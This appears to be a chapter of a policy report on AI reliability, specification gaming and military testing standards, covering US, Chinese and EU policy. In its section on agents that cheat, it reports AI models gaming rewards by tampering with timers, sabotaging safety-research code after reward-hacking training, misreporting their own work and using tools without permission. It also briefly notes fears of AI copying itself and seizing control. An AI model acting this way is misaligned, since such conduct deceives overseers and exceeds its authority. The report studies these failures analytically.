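The dispatcher's plan still earns 12 points, but the program's plan now earns only 4. Then breakdowns leave the army with six trucks. The best plan under the new score sends one truck to Camp A and five to Camp B, for nine points. But if Camp B is under attack and Camp A has a month's supplies, the commander would rather send all six to Camp B, which earns six points. The program would choose that plan only if a load for Camp B counted more than four times as much as a load for Camp A. Somebody has to set that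 weight and change it when the attack ends.

### Dozens of cases before 2023

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a well-known case of this failure in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. They trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, yet the program scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

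Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had collected around 60 such cases by 2020, when they discussed them in *Specification Gaming*. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The robot turned the red block upside down instead. Such lists show that the failure occurs in many kinds of learning system, but not how often, because nobody recorded how many systems worked as intended. Most of the cases come from games and simulations, where a bad result does little harm.

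One important exception was in the NSCAI's own material. Horvitz and colleagues mention in a footnote a commercial program that recommended which patients should get extra care, with the aim of reducing costs. It was used on millions of US patients and put Black patients at a substantial disadvantage. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had traced the cause in *Science* in 2019. The program predicted how much a patient would cost as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. The health system spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, so cost was the wrong thing to predict, even if the predictions were accurate.

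Horvitz and colleagues saw a close similarity to a military program for early identification of service members with potentially disabling conditions. They sensibly concluded that developers should consider bias from the start, but they discussed the case as a problem of fairness. An engineer looking for examples of badly chosen objectives would not have found it under that heading.

### A long-term risk

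NSTC's 2023 plan defines both words at the start of its chapter on safety and security. Safety means "mitigating against a system producing new harm", and security means monitoring a system's integrity. Both definitions come from the National Academies' *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021), a summary of a workshop sponsored by NIST. Elham Tabassi of NIST gave them in her welcoming remarks, as short explanations in a list of things NIST wanted to study. She later joined the team that wrote the 2023 plan.

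The convoy program fits these definitions badly. Nobody has tampered with it, so its integrity is intact. It is unsafe if an empty storeroom counts as a new harm, which seems reasonable, but a program that only wasted fuel to get a higher score might not count as unsafe. Specification failure often makes a system useless before it makes it dangerous, and a definition based on harm can miss the failure at that stage.

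The passage on building safe AI ends with three long-term risks: existential risk from artificial general intelligence, large disruptions once AI is part of everything people do, and specification gaming, in which a system "gradually learns to achieve numerical requirements but somehow avoids accomplishing the desired task".

That is a good description of the convoy program and the racing boat, and neither needed general intelligence. The drafters added that the long-term risks are difficult to quantify. The chance of a catastrophe is, but anyone who knows what the camps need can work out how badly the convoy program has done. By grouping the three together, the drafters treated a common engineering fault as a long-term risk, as distant as the most speculative danger in the plan.

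They probably did not do so out of ignorance, since the 27-member writing team included Michael Littman of the National Science Foundation, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that supplied most of the published cases. A more likely explanation is that the literature often discussed wrong goals and general intelligence together, because a wrong goal does the most damage in a very capable system. British officials made the same association in 2021, when they wrote about the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI. This explanation is a guess, because the documents do not show who decided on the order of the paragraph.

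### Goals as a security matter

A few lines later, the part on securing AI lists "appropriate metrics for goal alignment" among the open problems of AI security, alongside protection against attacks. A footnote refers to a workshop on AI and cybersecurity that NITRD's working groups held in June 2019. The workshop's detailed report is part of Vanderbilt University's *Final Report* (2020) to the Army Research Office, which paid for participants' travel.

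The people at that workshop warned that one component of a system may maximise its own goal at the expense of the whole, and that an attacker can exploit this. For example, an enemy who understood the convoy program could leave the short road alone and let the program abandon Camp B.

They also asked how a commander could express intent to an autonomous system that defends a network. They suggested starting with an order in ordinary language, which other AI techniques would translate into something the system could act on. In their example, the best decision may be to leave a dormant intruder alone, because removing it would disrupt the network more than the attack might. A system that earned a point for every intruder it removed would remove this one too, even if no attacker had tampered with its goal.

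Even so, a security team is an odd choice for measuring goals, because measuring how far R has drifted from V requires knowing V. The team can recognise an intruder or an altered file, but it has no special knowledge of what a camp needs or which patients are most ill.

### Verification and validation

The 2016 plan had distinguished verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks it against the user's need. Engineers verifying the first convoy program would confirm that no truck carries more than five tonnes or drives for more than eight hours, and that no other convoy plan yields more deliveries. The program would pass these checks. People validating it would ask the quartermaster at Camp B whether the deliveries met the camp's needs.

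Validation therefore looks like the natural place to catch a wrong goal, and some industries used it that way. According to the National Academies' summary of the 2021 workshop, Agus Sudjianto of the bank Wells Fargo said that people who validate financial models should examine unintended outcomes, such as discriminatory lending, as well as the models' outputs. David Palmer of the Federal Reserve Board wanted assessors to ask whether an approach was sound in concept and how it performed in the real world. NSTC took its definitions from this summary, so it had these remarks available.

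The official texts, however, tended to reduce validation to verification. The 2019 workshop report has a passage headed "Techniques for AI System Specification and Validation", but it calls for research on how to measure "specification compliance", which is verification. NSTC's summary of its safety chapter asks for better ways to test, validate and verify the "functionality and accuracy" of AI systems. The convoy program has the wrong goal but would meet both criteria, because it functions and counts its deliveries accurately.

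Horvitz and colleagues came closer by telling agencies to study outcomes in order to detect when "subtle assumptions" in a system's requirements produce results nobody wanted. The convoy program needs this check. But they put it in a paragraph on testing for fairness, so a team building a logistics tool with no obvious effect on anyone's rights could easily skip it.

There are also practical reasons why testers might neglect validation:

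- **It takes time.** If Camp B starts with 120 tonnes in store, it runs out only at the end of the third day. A two-day trial would show record deliveries and no shortage.
- **It requires someone who knows the need.** The workshop participants noted that in many fields only an expert in the subject can define a system's correct behaviour. The programmers may not have such a person on the team.
- **Users disagree.** The quartermasters of Camp A and Camp B would give different answers about how many trucks each should get. A tester can measure deliveries without settling the argument.

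The Defense Department's operational testing was suited to catching a wrong goal. In these tests, the people who will use a system try it under realistic conditions, partly to see whether it helps them do their job. Horvitz and colleagues expected such testing to become especially hard as AI systems grew more complex. The guidance and workshop reports gave testers little encouragement to question a system's goal. Individual testers may have done so anyway, but the evidence here does not include test records that could show it.

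### Two meanings of "alignment"

Among AI researchers, "alignment" usually means that a system pursues what its makers or users intend. At the 2021 workshop, Aleksander Madry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the word in a closely related sense when he described trustworthiness as a matter of alignment rather than prescription. He said a model can succeed at a task such as image recognition without having learned the concept its designers had in mind.

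The NSCAI's guidance mainly uses "aligned" in another sense, to mean that a system's behaviour agrees with the nation's laws and commitments. Horvitz and colleagues called their first section "Aligning Systems and Uses with American Values and the Rule of Law", and they include free speech, due process, privacy and equal protection among those values. For the armed forces, they add the law of armed conflict and ask for tools that help an operator tell active combatants from civilians and people who have surrendered.

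A system can be aligned in one sense but not the other, so checking for one kind of alignment reveals little about the other. The convoy program breaks no law and invades nobody's privacy, but it does not do what its commander wants. A surveillance system that finds a government's critics may do exactly what its owners want and still violate every value on the list.

Horvitz and colleagues justified treating them together by arguing that the weights engineers give to competing aims express values. A self-driving vehicle that gives more weight to speed, for example, must give less to safety. The truck weights in the convoy example are the same kind of choice.

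That argument holds only when people know they are choosing, because no technical rule can determine how much one camp matters compared with another. The programmers who counted deliveries were not trying to rank the camps. They used a convenient number and did not foresee what it would reward. They could have discovered the mistake by watching the trucks, but not by reviewing their own values.

The heading also affected what the commission's group asked researchers to do, because a heading about American values leads naturally to privacy but not to the study of faulty rewards. The section ends by recommending future research mainly on privacy, including ways to compute with encrypted data and to pool data without sharing it. The group did not propose research on detecting when an objective differs from what its author meant.

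NSTC separated the two meanings of "alignment" again in 2023 but didn't explain the difference. The chapter on ethics calls for research on "values-aligned" systems, and the chapter on safety and security mentions "goal alignment". In January 2026, a Defense Department memo accepted the risk of "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed, and the phrase could still be read either way.

### The case for leaving goals until later

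An official with a limited budget could sensibly deal with snow and painted roofs before wrong goals. Much of the military AI of the period classified or detected things, and a classifier has the fairly simple goal of giving the same label a careful person would. An analyst sees its mistakes and can ignore them. Most of the published cases of reward hacking involved programs that chose long series of actions, usually in simulations, and the armed forces did not yet rely on many such programs.

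The defence works for a single classifier whose output goes to a person, but it is weaker when the output goes to another program. Horvitz and colleagues describe a possible chain in which one system tracks and classifies objects, a second prioritizes targets, and a third matches weapons to them. The first system may have a simple goal, but the second needs a ranking of what matters, and its makers can get that ranking wrong.

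Classifiers can also learn something other than what their makers wanted. Katherine Heller of Duke University and Google told the 2021 workshop about models trained to recognise serious skin lesions. The training pictures typically showed patients who had already had surgery, so the models relied heavily on surgical scars. They scored well on the measure their makers had chosen but did poorly on patients who still needed surgery. Distribution shift partly explains this, since the new patients had no scars, but the measure had also rewarded the models for finding scars all along.

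This defence also fits some documents better than others. The Defense Department's 2019 strategy summary concerned military systems, many of them classifiers. NSTC's plan covered research for the whole federal government, and only one member of its writing team came from a defence body, the Missile Defense Agency. The plan also discussed generative AI, including language models. Developers commonly finish training a language model by rewarding answers that people rate highly, but those answers may not be correct or useful. By May 2023, it was no longer accurate to describe the systems the plan covered as having simple goals.

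### Agents that cheat, and a cancelled release

Reward hacking has since become a routine problem in commercial AI. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. For example, when asked to make a program run faster, it might interfere with the timer. On a larger set of software tasks, it cheated in less than 1 percent of attempts. METR thought the difference was partly because the model could see how the research tasks were scored. When METR asked whether the user wanted such cheating, the model answered no, so it had not simply misunderstood the request.

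Giving a system the wrong goal in one setting can also change its behaviour in others. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks whose scoring rewarded cheating. After learning to cheat, the model also became more deceptive in unrelated tests. When the researchers asked it to help with code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. They had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary products.

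In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. It had planned to introduce the model in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but did worse than the previous model in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission, using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

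Neither fault is in itself reward hacking. A system can exceed its authority without exploiting a score, and the news accounts do not establish what in the model's training caused the behaviour. A faulty reward is one possible cause, since rewarding a model for finished tasks does little to encourage it to stop and ask. The testers found a gap between what users wanted and what the system did, in a product only days or weeks from release. Their testing was a form of validation, and the result decided whether the company would sell the model. OpenAI set the standard and judged the result itself.

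These faults also make the older mistake of setting the wrong goal harder to catch. The convoy program reported its deliveries accurately, so the quartermaster could see from the daily figures that nothing was going to Camp B. An agent with Astra's faults might hire a civilian haulier without permission or report a delivery that never took place. The army could not then rely on the agent's records and would have to count the crates at the camp.

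## What did the promise of "reliable" AI commit anyone to?

The Department of Defense promised "reliable" AI in its strategy summary of February 2019, and a year later it made reliability one of its five ethical principles for AI. In engineering, a reliability claim states a probability and the conditions under which it holds, but the principle gives no probability and leaves the department to define the conditions. The principle therefore committed the department to testing its AI, but not to any particular result. In 2026 the department fell out with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, partly over whether AI was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and neither side publicly named a failure rate that would have settled the question.

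### From the Board's draft to the department's text

In July 2018 the US Department of Defense asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee of outside advisers, to propose ethical principles for AI. After 15 months of consultation, the board published its *AI Principles* in October 2019. The department adopted its own version on 24 February 2020 and announced it in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. Both versions say that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, but their explanations of "reliable" and "governable" differ.

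| | Board, October 2019 | Department, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable:** where the promise applies | "explicit, well-defined domain of use" | "explicit, well-defined uses" |
| What testers examine | "safety, security, and robustness" | "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| What must happen | Systems "should be tested and assured" | Systems "will be subject to testing and assurance" |
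| **Governable:** what a system should avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| How it stops | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" |
| What should lead to a stop | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the differences to lawyers, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*. Some of the changes matter to a tester, even if the lawyers may have meant only to tidy the text. A "use" can be just a purpose, such as finding vehicles in aerial photographs, while a "domain of use" more naturally includes conditions such as the season and the terrain. The vehicle finder trained on summer photographs is therefore outside its domain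 in January, even though its use is still well defined.

Replacing "robustness" with "effectiveness" had both advantages and drawbacks. The convoy program that sent every truck to Camp A might do so robustly, in any weather, but no commander would call it effective. Testing for effectiveness is therefore more likely to catch a wrong goal. But the new wording drops the reminder to test under different conditions, and a model that is effective on the day of the test can be useless by the next season. The third change is also easy to overlook. A system can be "subject to testing" and fail, but testers cannot be said to have assured a system that failed.

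### Which failures the two principles cover

The Board explained its wording at length in a supporting document, also called *AI Principles*. It listed adversarial attacks, model inversion and distributional shift under "reliable", and asked for measures that would reveal a badly specified goal. The term covered almost every type of failure that researchers had distinguished.

| Failure | Under "reliable" | Under "governable" |
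|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Named, but the promise holds only inside the domain of use | The system should notice that it has left its domain |
| Adversarial examples | Named | Attack is on a list of failures that designers should prepare for |
| Data poisoning | Falls under "security" | A person can switch the system off after noticing the effect |
| Specification failure | A badly specified goal is one of the things to measure | The system should "fulfill" its intended function |
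| Careless data work | The Board wanted checks on new data | Little help |

In a footnote, the Board gave distributional shift an unusual meaning, describing it as something that happens to a system that keeps learning after deployment and picks up unwanted behaviour in its new surroundings. The Board cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for this, but the paper does not limit the problem to such systems. The vehicle finder does not learn in service, so its trouble with snow would not meet the Board's definition.

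The "governable" principle was meant to handle systems that operate outside their domain. The Defense Innovation Board wanted such systems to detect when they are outside it and then request guidance from a human operator or stop. This works well when the failure is visible, as when a drone turns the wrong way, but less well when a model classifies an image of a snow-covered truck as an empty road, because neither the model nor its operator has any sign of the error.

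The Board did not require every AI system to have an off switch. It noted that the department already uses weapons that nobody can recall after a certain point, and it worried that a stricter rule for AI could constrain the armed forces. Its draft mentioned automated shutdown, which could matter when two systems' responses to each other escalate faster than people can follow. The department's version does not specify whether a person or a machine stops the system, so it permits automated shutdown but does not require it.

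### How many trials without a failure?

To show that the vehicle finder is reliable, an engineer has to choose two numbers. The first, R, is the reliability to demonstrate, such as 99 percent of photographs handled correctly. The second, C, is the confidence, which measures how hard it would be for a model less reliable than R to pass the test by luck.

If a model handles each photograph correctly with probability R, and the result for one photograph has no influence on the next, the probability of n correct results in a row is R multiplied by itself n times. A model with a reliability below R would do this even less often. The tester therefore chooses n so that such a run of luck has a probability of at most 1 − C:

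Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(R) is negative, gives the number of trials:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 99 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, so the tester needs 299 photographs without a single failure. For 99.9 percent reliability, the tester needs 2,995. At this level of confidence, the number is about 3 divided by the failure rate the owner will accept, so each extra nine of reliability makes the test about ten times as long.

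The 95 percent figure means that a model with a reliability below 99 percent would pass this test less than one time in twenty, not that the model being tested has a 95 percent chance of being good enough.

Good models can also fail the test. A model that is right 99.5 percent of the time has half the permitted failure rate, but it gets through 299 photographs without an error only about 22 percent of the time. If the tester agrees beforehand to allow one failure, the test grows to 473 photographs. A supplier who wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build a much better model than the contract requires or pay for a longer test.

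### Photographs from the wrong days

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that the tester draws them at random from the conditions of use. Independence is easier to violate by accident. Suppose a tester collects 300 photographs on ten flights, and the light and terrain on each flight decide whether the model gets all 30 of that flight's photographs right. The tester effectively has ten trials, and ten trials without a failure show a reliability of only about 74 percent at 95 percent confidence.

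Distribution shift breaks the other assumption. Suppose the model is right 99.5 percent of the time in summer and 60 percent of the time when there is snow on the ground. It may well pass a test of 299 summer photographs, and the result will be true of summer. If snow lies for a quarter of the year, the reliability over the whole year is

0.75 × 0.995 + 0.25 × 0.60 ≈ 0.90

and a unit that starts using the model in January gets 60 percent. More summer photographs would only make the tester more certain about summer.

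Testers can fix this if they know what the conditions will be. They could draw photographs from the whole year, but the average would hide poor results in winter. Or they could test each combination of conditions separately. Four kinds of weather, three kinds of light and five kinds of terrain make 60 combinations, which would require 17,940 photographs at 299 each. Even then, the tests would cover only the conditions that somebody thought to list.

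The formula assumes a random draw, an assumption that fails completely when an opponent chooses the inputs. Suppose there are 10,000 patterns that someone could paint on a truck roof, and exactly one of them hides the truck from the model. A tester who tries 299 patterns at random will miss the dangerous one 97 percent of the time. A tester who tries all 10,000 will find it, but will still calculate a reliability of 99.99 percent. If an enemy finds the same pattern and paints it on every truck, the model's reliability against that enemy is zero.

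Red teams can still provide useful evidence about opponents by reporting how long they searched, what they knew about the model and what they found. The Board listed "adaptive red teaming" among the methods it wanted for AI reliability. But no formula converts a month of unsuccessful attacks into a figure such as 99 percent, because the next attacker may be cleverer or better informed.

### What "defined uses" can and cannot do

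Limiting a system to defined uses makes distribution shift more manageable, because a tester then knows which conditions to sample. A commander also knows when to stop trusting the model, and an investigator can later compare the defined uses with the records. The Board wanted logs of who used a system and for what purpose, partly to prevent harm from "off-label use".

The way a system's domain is defined can also make a weak system look good. If a model fails at dusk, its supplier can remove dusk from the definition, and the model will then pass. That is honest as long as everyone reads the definition, but it leaves the commander without a tool at dusk, when the enemy moves. The Board admitted that defining the domain can be "incredibly difficult" for systems that keep learning, and that traditional testing is not enough for them.

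General-purpose language models are harder to test, even if their developers freeze them before release. Officers might ask the same model to summarise a report, translate an intercepted message or draft a plan of attack, and testers learn very little about the plans by checking the summaries. Users also change what they ask for as they learn what the model does well, so a sample of last month's requests may not represent next month's. Testers also have to define a failure before they can count failures, which is simple for a missed truck but not for a mediocre plan.

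Models are less reliable on longer tasks. If a task takes 100 steps, a model has a 99 percent chance of getting each step right, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result, the model will complete the task correctly only about 37 percent of the time. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do better, but testers then have to measure success on the whole task rather than rely on figures for single steps.

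A department can respond by approving a language model for a short list of tasks and testing it on each one. In January 2026 a memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth moved away from such limits by ordering that every department contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". The order does not strictly contradict the 2020 principle, since the department could still define narrower uses for itself. But "lawful" does not specify the conditions in which a model works, and no tester could draw a random sample from all lawful uses.

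### Confidence in which claim?

The NSCAI, chaired like the Board by Eric Schmidt, preferred the phrase "justified confidence" and called a chapter of its 2021 report "Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems". It took the phrase from an engineering standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim is true or will come true.

Engineers who follow the standard write an assurance case: a claim, the evidence for it and an argument connecting the two. For the vehicle finder, the claim might be that it handles 99 percent of daylight photographs correctly when there is no snow. The evidence might be 299 photographs without a failure, each from a different flight. The argument would be that the tester chose those flights at random from the kind the unit will fly. The engineers would also write down their assumptions, such as that no enemy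 is painting roofs and that nobody has retrained the model since the test. A critic can challenge any of these parts.

This is a better way to think about opponents than the formula, because an assurance case can include a red team's report or the presence of a second sensor, neither of which can be expressed as a number of trials. But the commission's title refers to confidence in AI systems, while the standard refers to confidence in a claim. This matters because the same model can deserve great confidence in July and none in January. The standard also lets the people responsible decide how much confidence is enough, as the department's principle does.

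### "Simply not reliable enough"

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about that decision. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The terms of use barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

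In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was first author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In a January 2026 email he told the department that the limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations.

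Amodei (2026) made the argument public on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The statement said that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Amodei added that such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgment of trained troops, and that the department had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. Amodei's objection to mass surveillance rested mainly on democratic values.

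The department's public answer was about authority. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said the same day that it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons or in mass domestic surveillance, but wanted AI for "all lawful purposes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Parnell called this a common-sense request that would stop Anthropic from putting military operations at risk. At a meeting two days earlier, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Neither man disputed in these remarks what Amodei said about reliability. The department was not publicly known to be using any such model in autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

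Amodei's claim is plausible, but the statement gives no failure rate, no conditions and no threshold for a better model to meet. Suppose a commander would accept one wrongful attack in 10,000 engagements. Showing this at 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure, and the result would still not cover an enemy who was trying to deceive the weapon. Requiring such trials would be cautious and would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the weapon. A comparison with soldiers, who also make mistakes, would be fairer than a demand for perfection. The Defense Innovation Board had recommended in 2019 that the department develop benchmarks that include human performance. With results from such benchmarks, both sides could have argued about measured performance as well as their own authority.

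The department's position also had merit. A supplier knows its model but not the mission, the alternatives or the consequences of going without it. The department has its own approval process for autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. Anthropic accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. An elected government has a good claim to make the final decision on whether a weapon is reliable enough, but that authority doesn't affect how reliable the weapon is.

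### From an unreliable model to an untrusted supplier

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on government systems, and formalized the designation in early March. Anthropic challenged it in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

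In the California case, the dispute over reliability shifted from the model to the company. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The judge found that the government's remaining concern was "trust", since it argued that it could not trust a company so critical of it to protect the integrity of its models. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and called the government's measures unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism.

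The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the case under the other law, was more sympathetic to the government and in April refused to suspend the designation. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, welcomed the decision and said the military needed "full access" to Anthropic's models if it was to build them into sensitive systems, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic had cited the limits of its models as a reason to restrict their use. At a hearing in May, however, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI, together with the government's lack of trust in the supplier, was reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

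The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported. The petition was still pending in November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that the full court would probably grant a rehearing. A rehearing would address how far the Secretary's powers extend, so neither outcome would settle how reliable a model has to be before it can select and attack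 a target.

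## Did other governments draw the lines in different places?

China, the European Union, NATO and the United Kingdom wrote about the same failures as the Pentagon but sorted them differently. The British Ministry of Defence defined "reliable", "robust" and "secure" separately in a directive its staff must follow. EU lawmakers put accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs of a statute, but exempted military systems from it. NATO adopted much of the Pentagon's language on reliability and promised certification. One ordinary Chinese word means both safety and security, so officials who want to distinguish them have to do so in the details of their texts.

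### China: one word for safety and security

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its AI development plan in July 2017. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan calls for the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI", and later for applications that are "secure and controllable". "Safe" and "secure" both translate the same Chinese word, *anquan*, so the translators had to choose between them from context.

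An English reader could therefore see a distinction between safety and security that the Chinese drafters did not make. Chinese officials can still tell an accident from an attack, since Chinese has exact terms for adversarial examples and poisoned data. The double meaning matters most in headings and job titles, where one word may determine what an office is responsible for.

The plan uses the word "security" broadly. The paragraph under the heading "Establish an AI security supervision and evaluation system" (DigiChina's translation) covers state secrets, employment, social ethics, privacy and the protection of AI products from cyber attack. The State Council also wanted systematic test methods, a shared test platform, and evaluations of how complex, uncertain and interpretable a system is. The paragraph doesn't mention any of the vehicle finder's failures, so a test centre would have had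 to decide for itself whether to test for problems with snow or painted roofs.

A much more detailed list came in September 2024, in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). TC260 is the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and its framework is voluntary. It divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. Most of the vehicle finder's failures have a place among the inherent risks:

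| Failure | Closest entry in the 2024 framework | Separate entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Weak robustness, in changing surroundings or under malicious interference | No, shared with attacks |
| Painted truck roof | Adversarial attack | Yes |
| Planted training images | Improper content and poisoning in training data | No, shared with illegal, false or biased content |
| Careless labels | Poor annotation | Yes |
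| Wrong goal | None; the nearest is a future AI that escapes human control | No |

So the list separates several accidents from attacks, even though its title does not. It also includes careless labelling, which Siva Kumar and colleagues left off their list. But "robustness" is as ambiguous here as in the Pentagon's strategy, and the remedies are less distinct than the risks. A single measure, having developers follow secure development standards, is meant to remove security flaws, reduce discrimination and improve robustness.

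The framework has no entry for an ordinary wrong goal, such as the convoy program's. It warns instead that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take control from people. NSTC made a similar choice in 2023 when it listed specification gaming among the long-term risks, but it at least named the fault.

TC260 revised the framework in September 2025. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the new version keeps the old structure, refines the classes of risk and adds principles for grading them. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control over AI. The framework's name can correctly be translated into English in two ways. TC260 uses "safety", while CADE uses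 "security" in *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework*.

China's most specific tests are for chatbots and mostly concern content. In February 2024 TC260 issued requirements for generative AI services offered to the public. Developers must inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Unacceptable items include those that threaten the political order or promote discrimination. These requirements came out seven months before the framework, so they cannot have been based on the framework's list of risks.

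The 96 percent rule is precise but does little against poisoning. Suppose a regulator applied it to the vehicle finder's 100,000 training images, 100 of which show trucks with orange squares and carry a false label. A random sample of 4,000 would contain about four of these poisoned images. Even if the inspectors caught all four, they would accept 99.9 percent of the sample, and the collection would pass.

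The framework and the chatbot requirements are civilian documents and reveal little about how the People's Liberation Army tests its systems. The 2017 plan covers both the civilian and military sectors and encourages them to share technology and technical standards, but it contains no test for a military system.

### The European Union: accidents in one paragraph, attacks in the next

European officials also began with a broad term. In April 2019 a panel of 52 experts advising the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. One of its seven requirements, "technical robustness and safety", covered resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility, so it put deliberate attacks and accidental failures under the same heading.

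*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) traced the wording from those guidelines to the Commission's 2021 draft law, which listed cybersecurity as a separate requirement alongside accuracy and robustness. Lawmakers kept the three terms in Article 15 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, law enforcement and the running of critical infrastructure. These must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The article's fourth paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and its fifth covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter how a system is used or what it produces. The fifth lists data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained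 components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the Act uses "robustness" for problems with unintentional causes and "cybersecurity" for attacks.

If a road authority used the vehicle finder as a safety component in managing traffic, Article 15's paragraph on errors and faults would cover its trouble with snow, and the paragraph on third parties would cover the painted roof and orange squares. Article 10, on data quality, would cover the contractor's careless labels. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) analysed Articles 9 to 15 and classified six of the eight requirements in Article 15 as addressing risks specific to AI. It found that Article 15 addressed a broader range of these risks than any of the other articles.

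The Act has no term for a wrong goal, but two of its provisions could reveal one. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to state what a system is designed to optimise for. The engineers who told the vehicle finder to maximise detections would have to write that down, and an assessor could object. Article 9 requires developers to test the system against measures and thresholds that are set beforehand and suit its intended purpose. The provider defines that purpose, so a provider who misunderstood what the road authority needed could still pass its own test.

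### What lawyers and engineers dispute in Article 15

The AI Act separates robustness from cybersecurity more clearly than EU law as a whole does. Nolte and colleagues point to a conflict with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include unintended events. A power cut that disables a server can therefore be a cybersecurity problem under that act, but it looks like a robustness problem under the AI Act. A company that must comply with both laws may have to classify the same event differently under each.

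Legal writers also use the terms differently. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) covers non-adversarial robustness elsewhere, but in its discussion of Article 15 it uses "robustness" for a system's ability to keep working when people deliberately try to get around its safeguards. Nolte and colleagues assign that ability to cybersecurity, so a supplier who consulted both could not be sure which requirement a test against attackers was meant to satisfy.

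The Act's performance standards are vague as well. A system must have an "appropriate" level of robustness but also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. A provider could read the first phrase as allowing it to stop improving a system once it is good enough for its purpose, and the second as requiring it to continue as long as improvement is possible. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) found that the Act did not define robustness specifically enough, even with work on technical standards under way.

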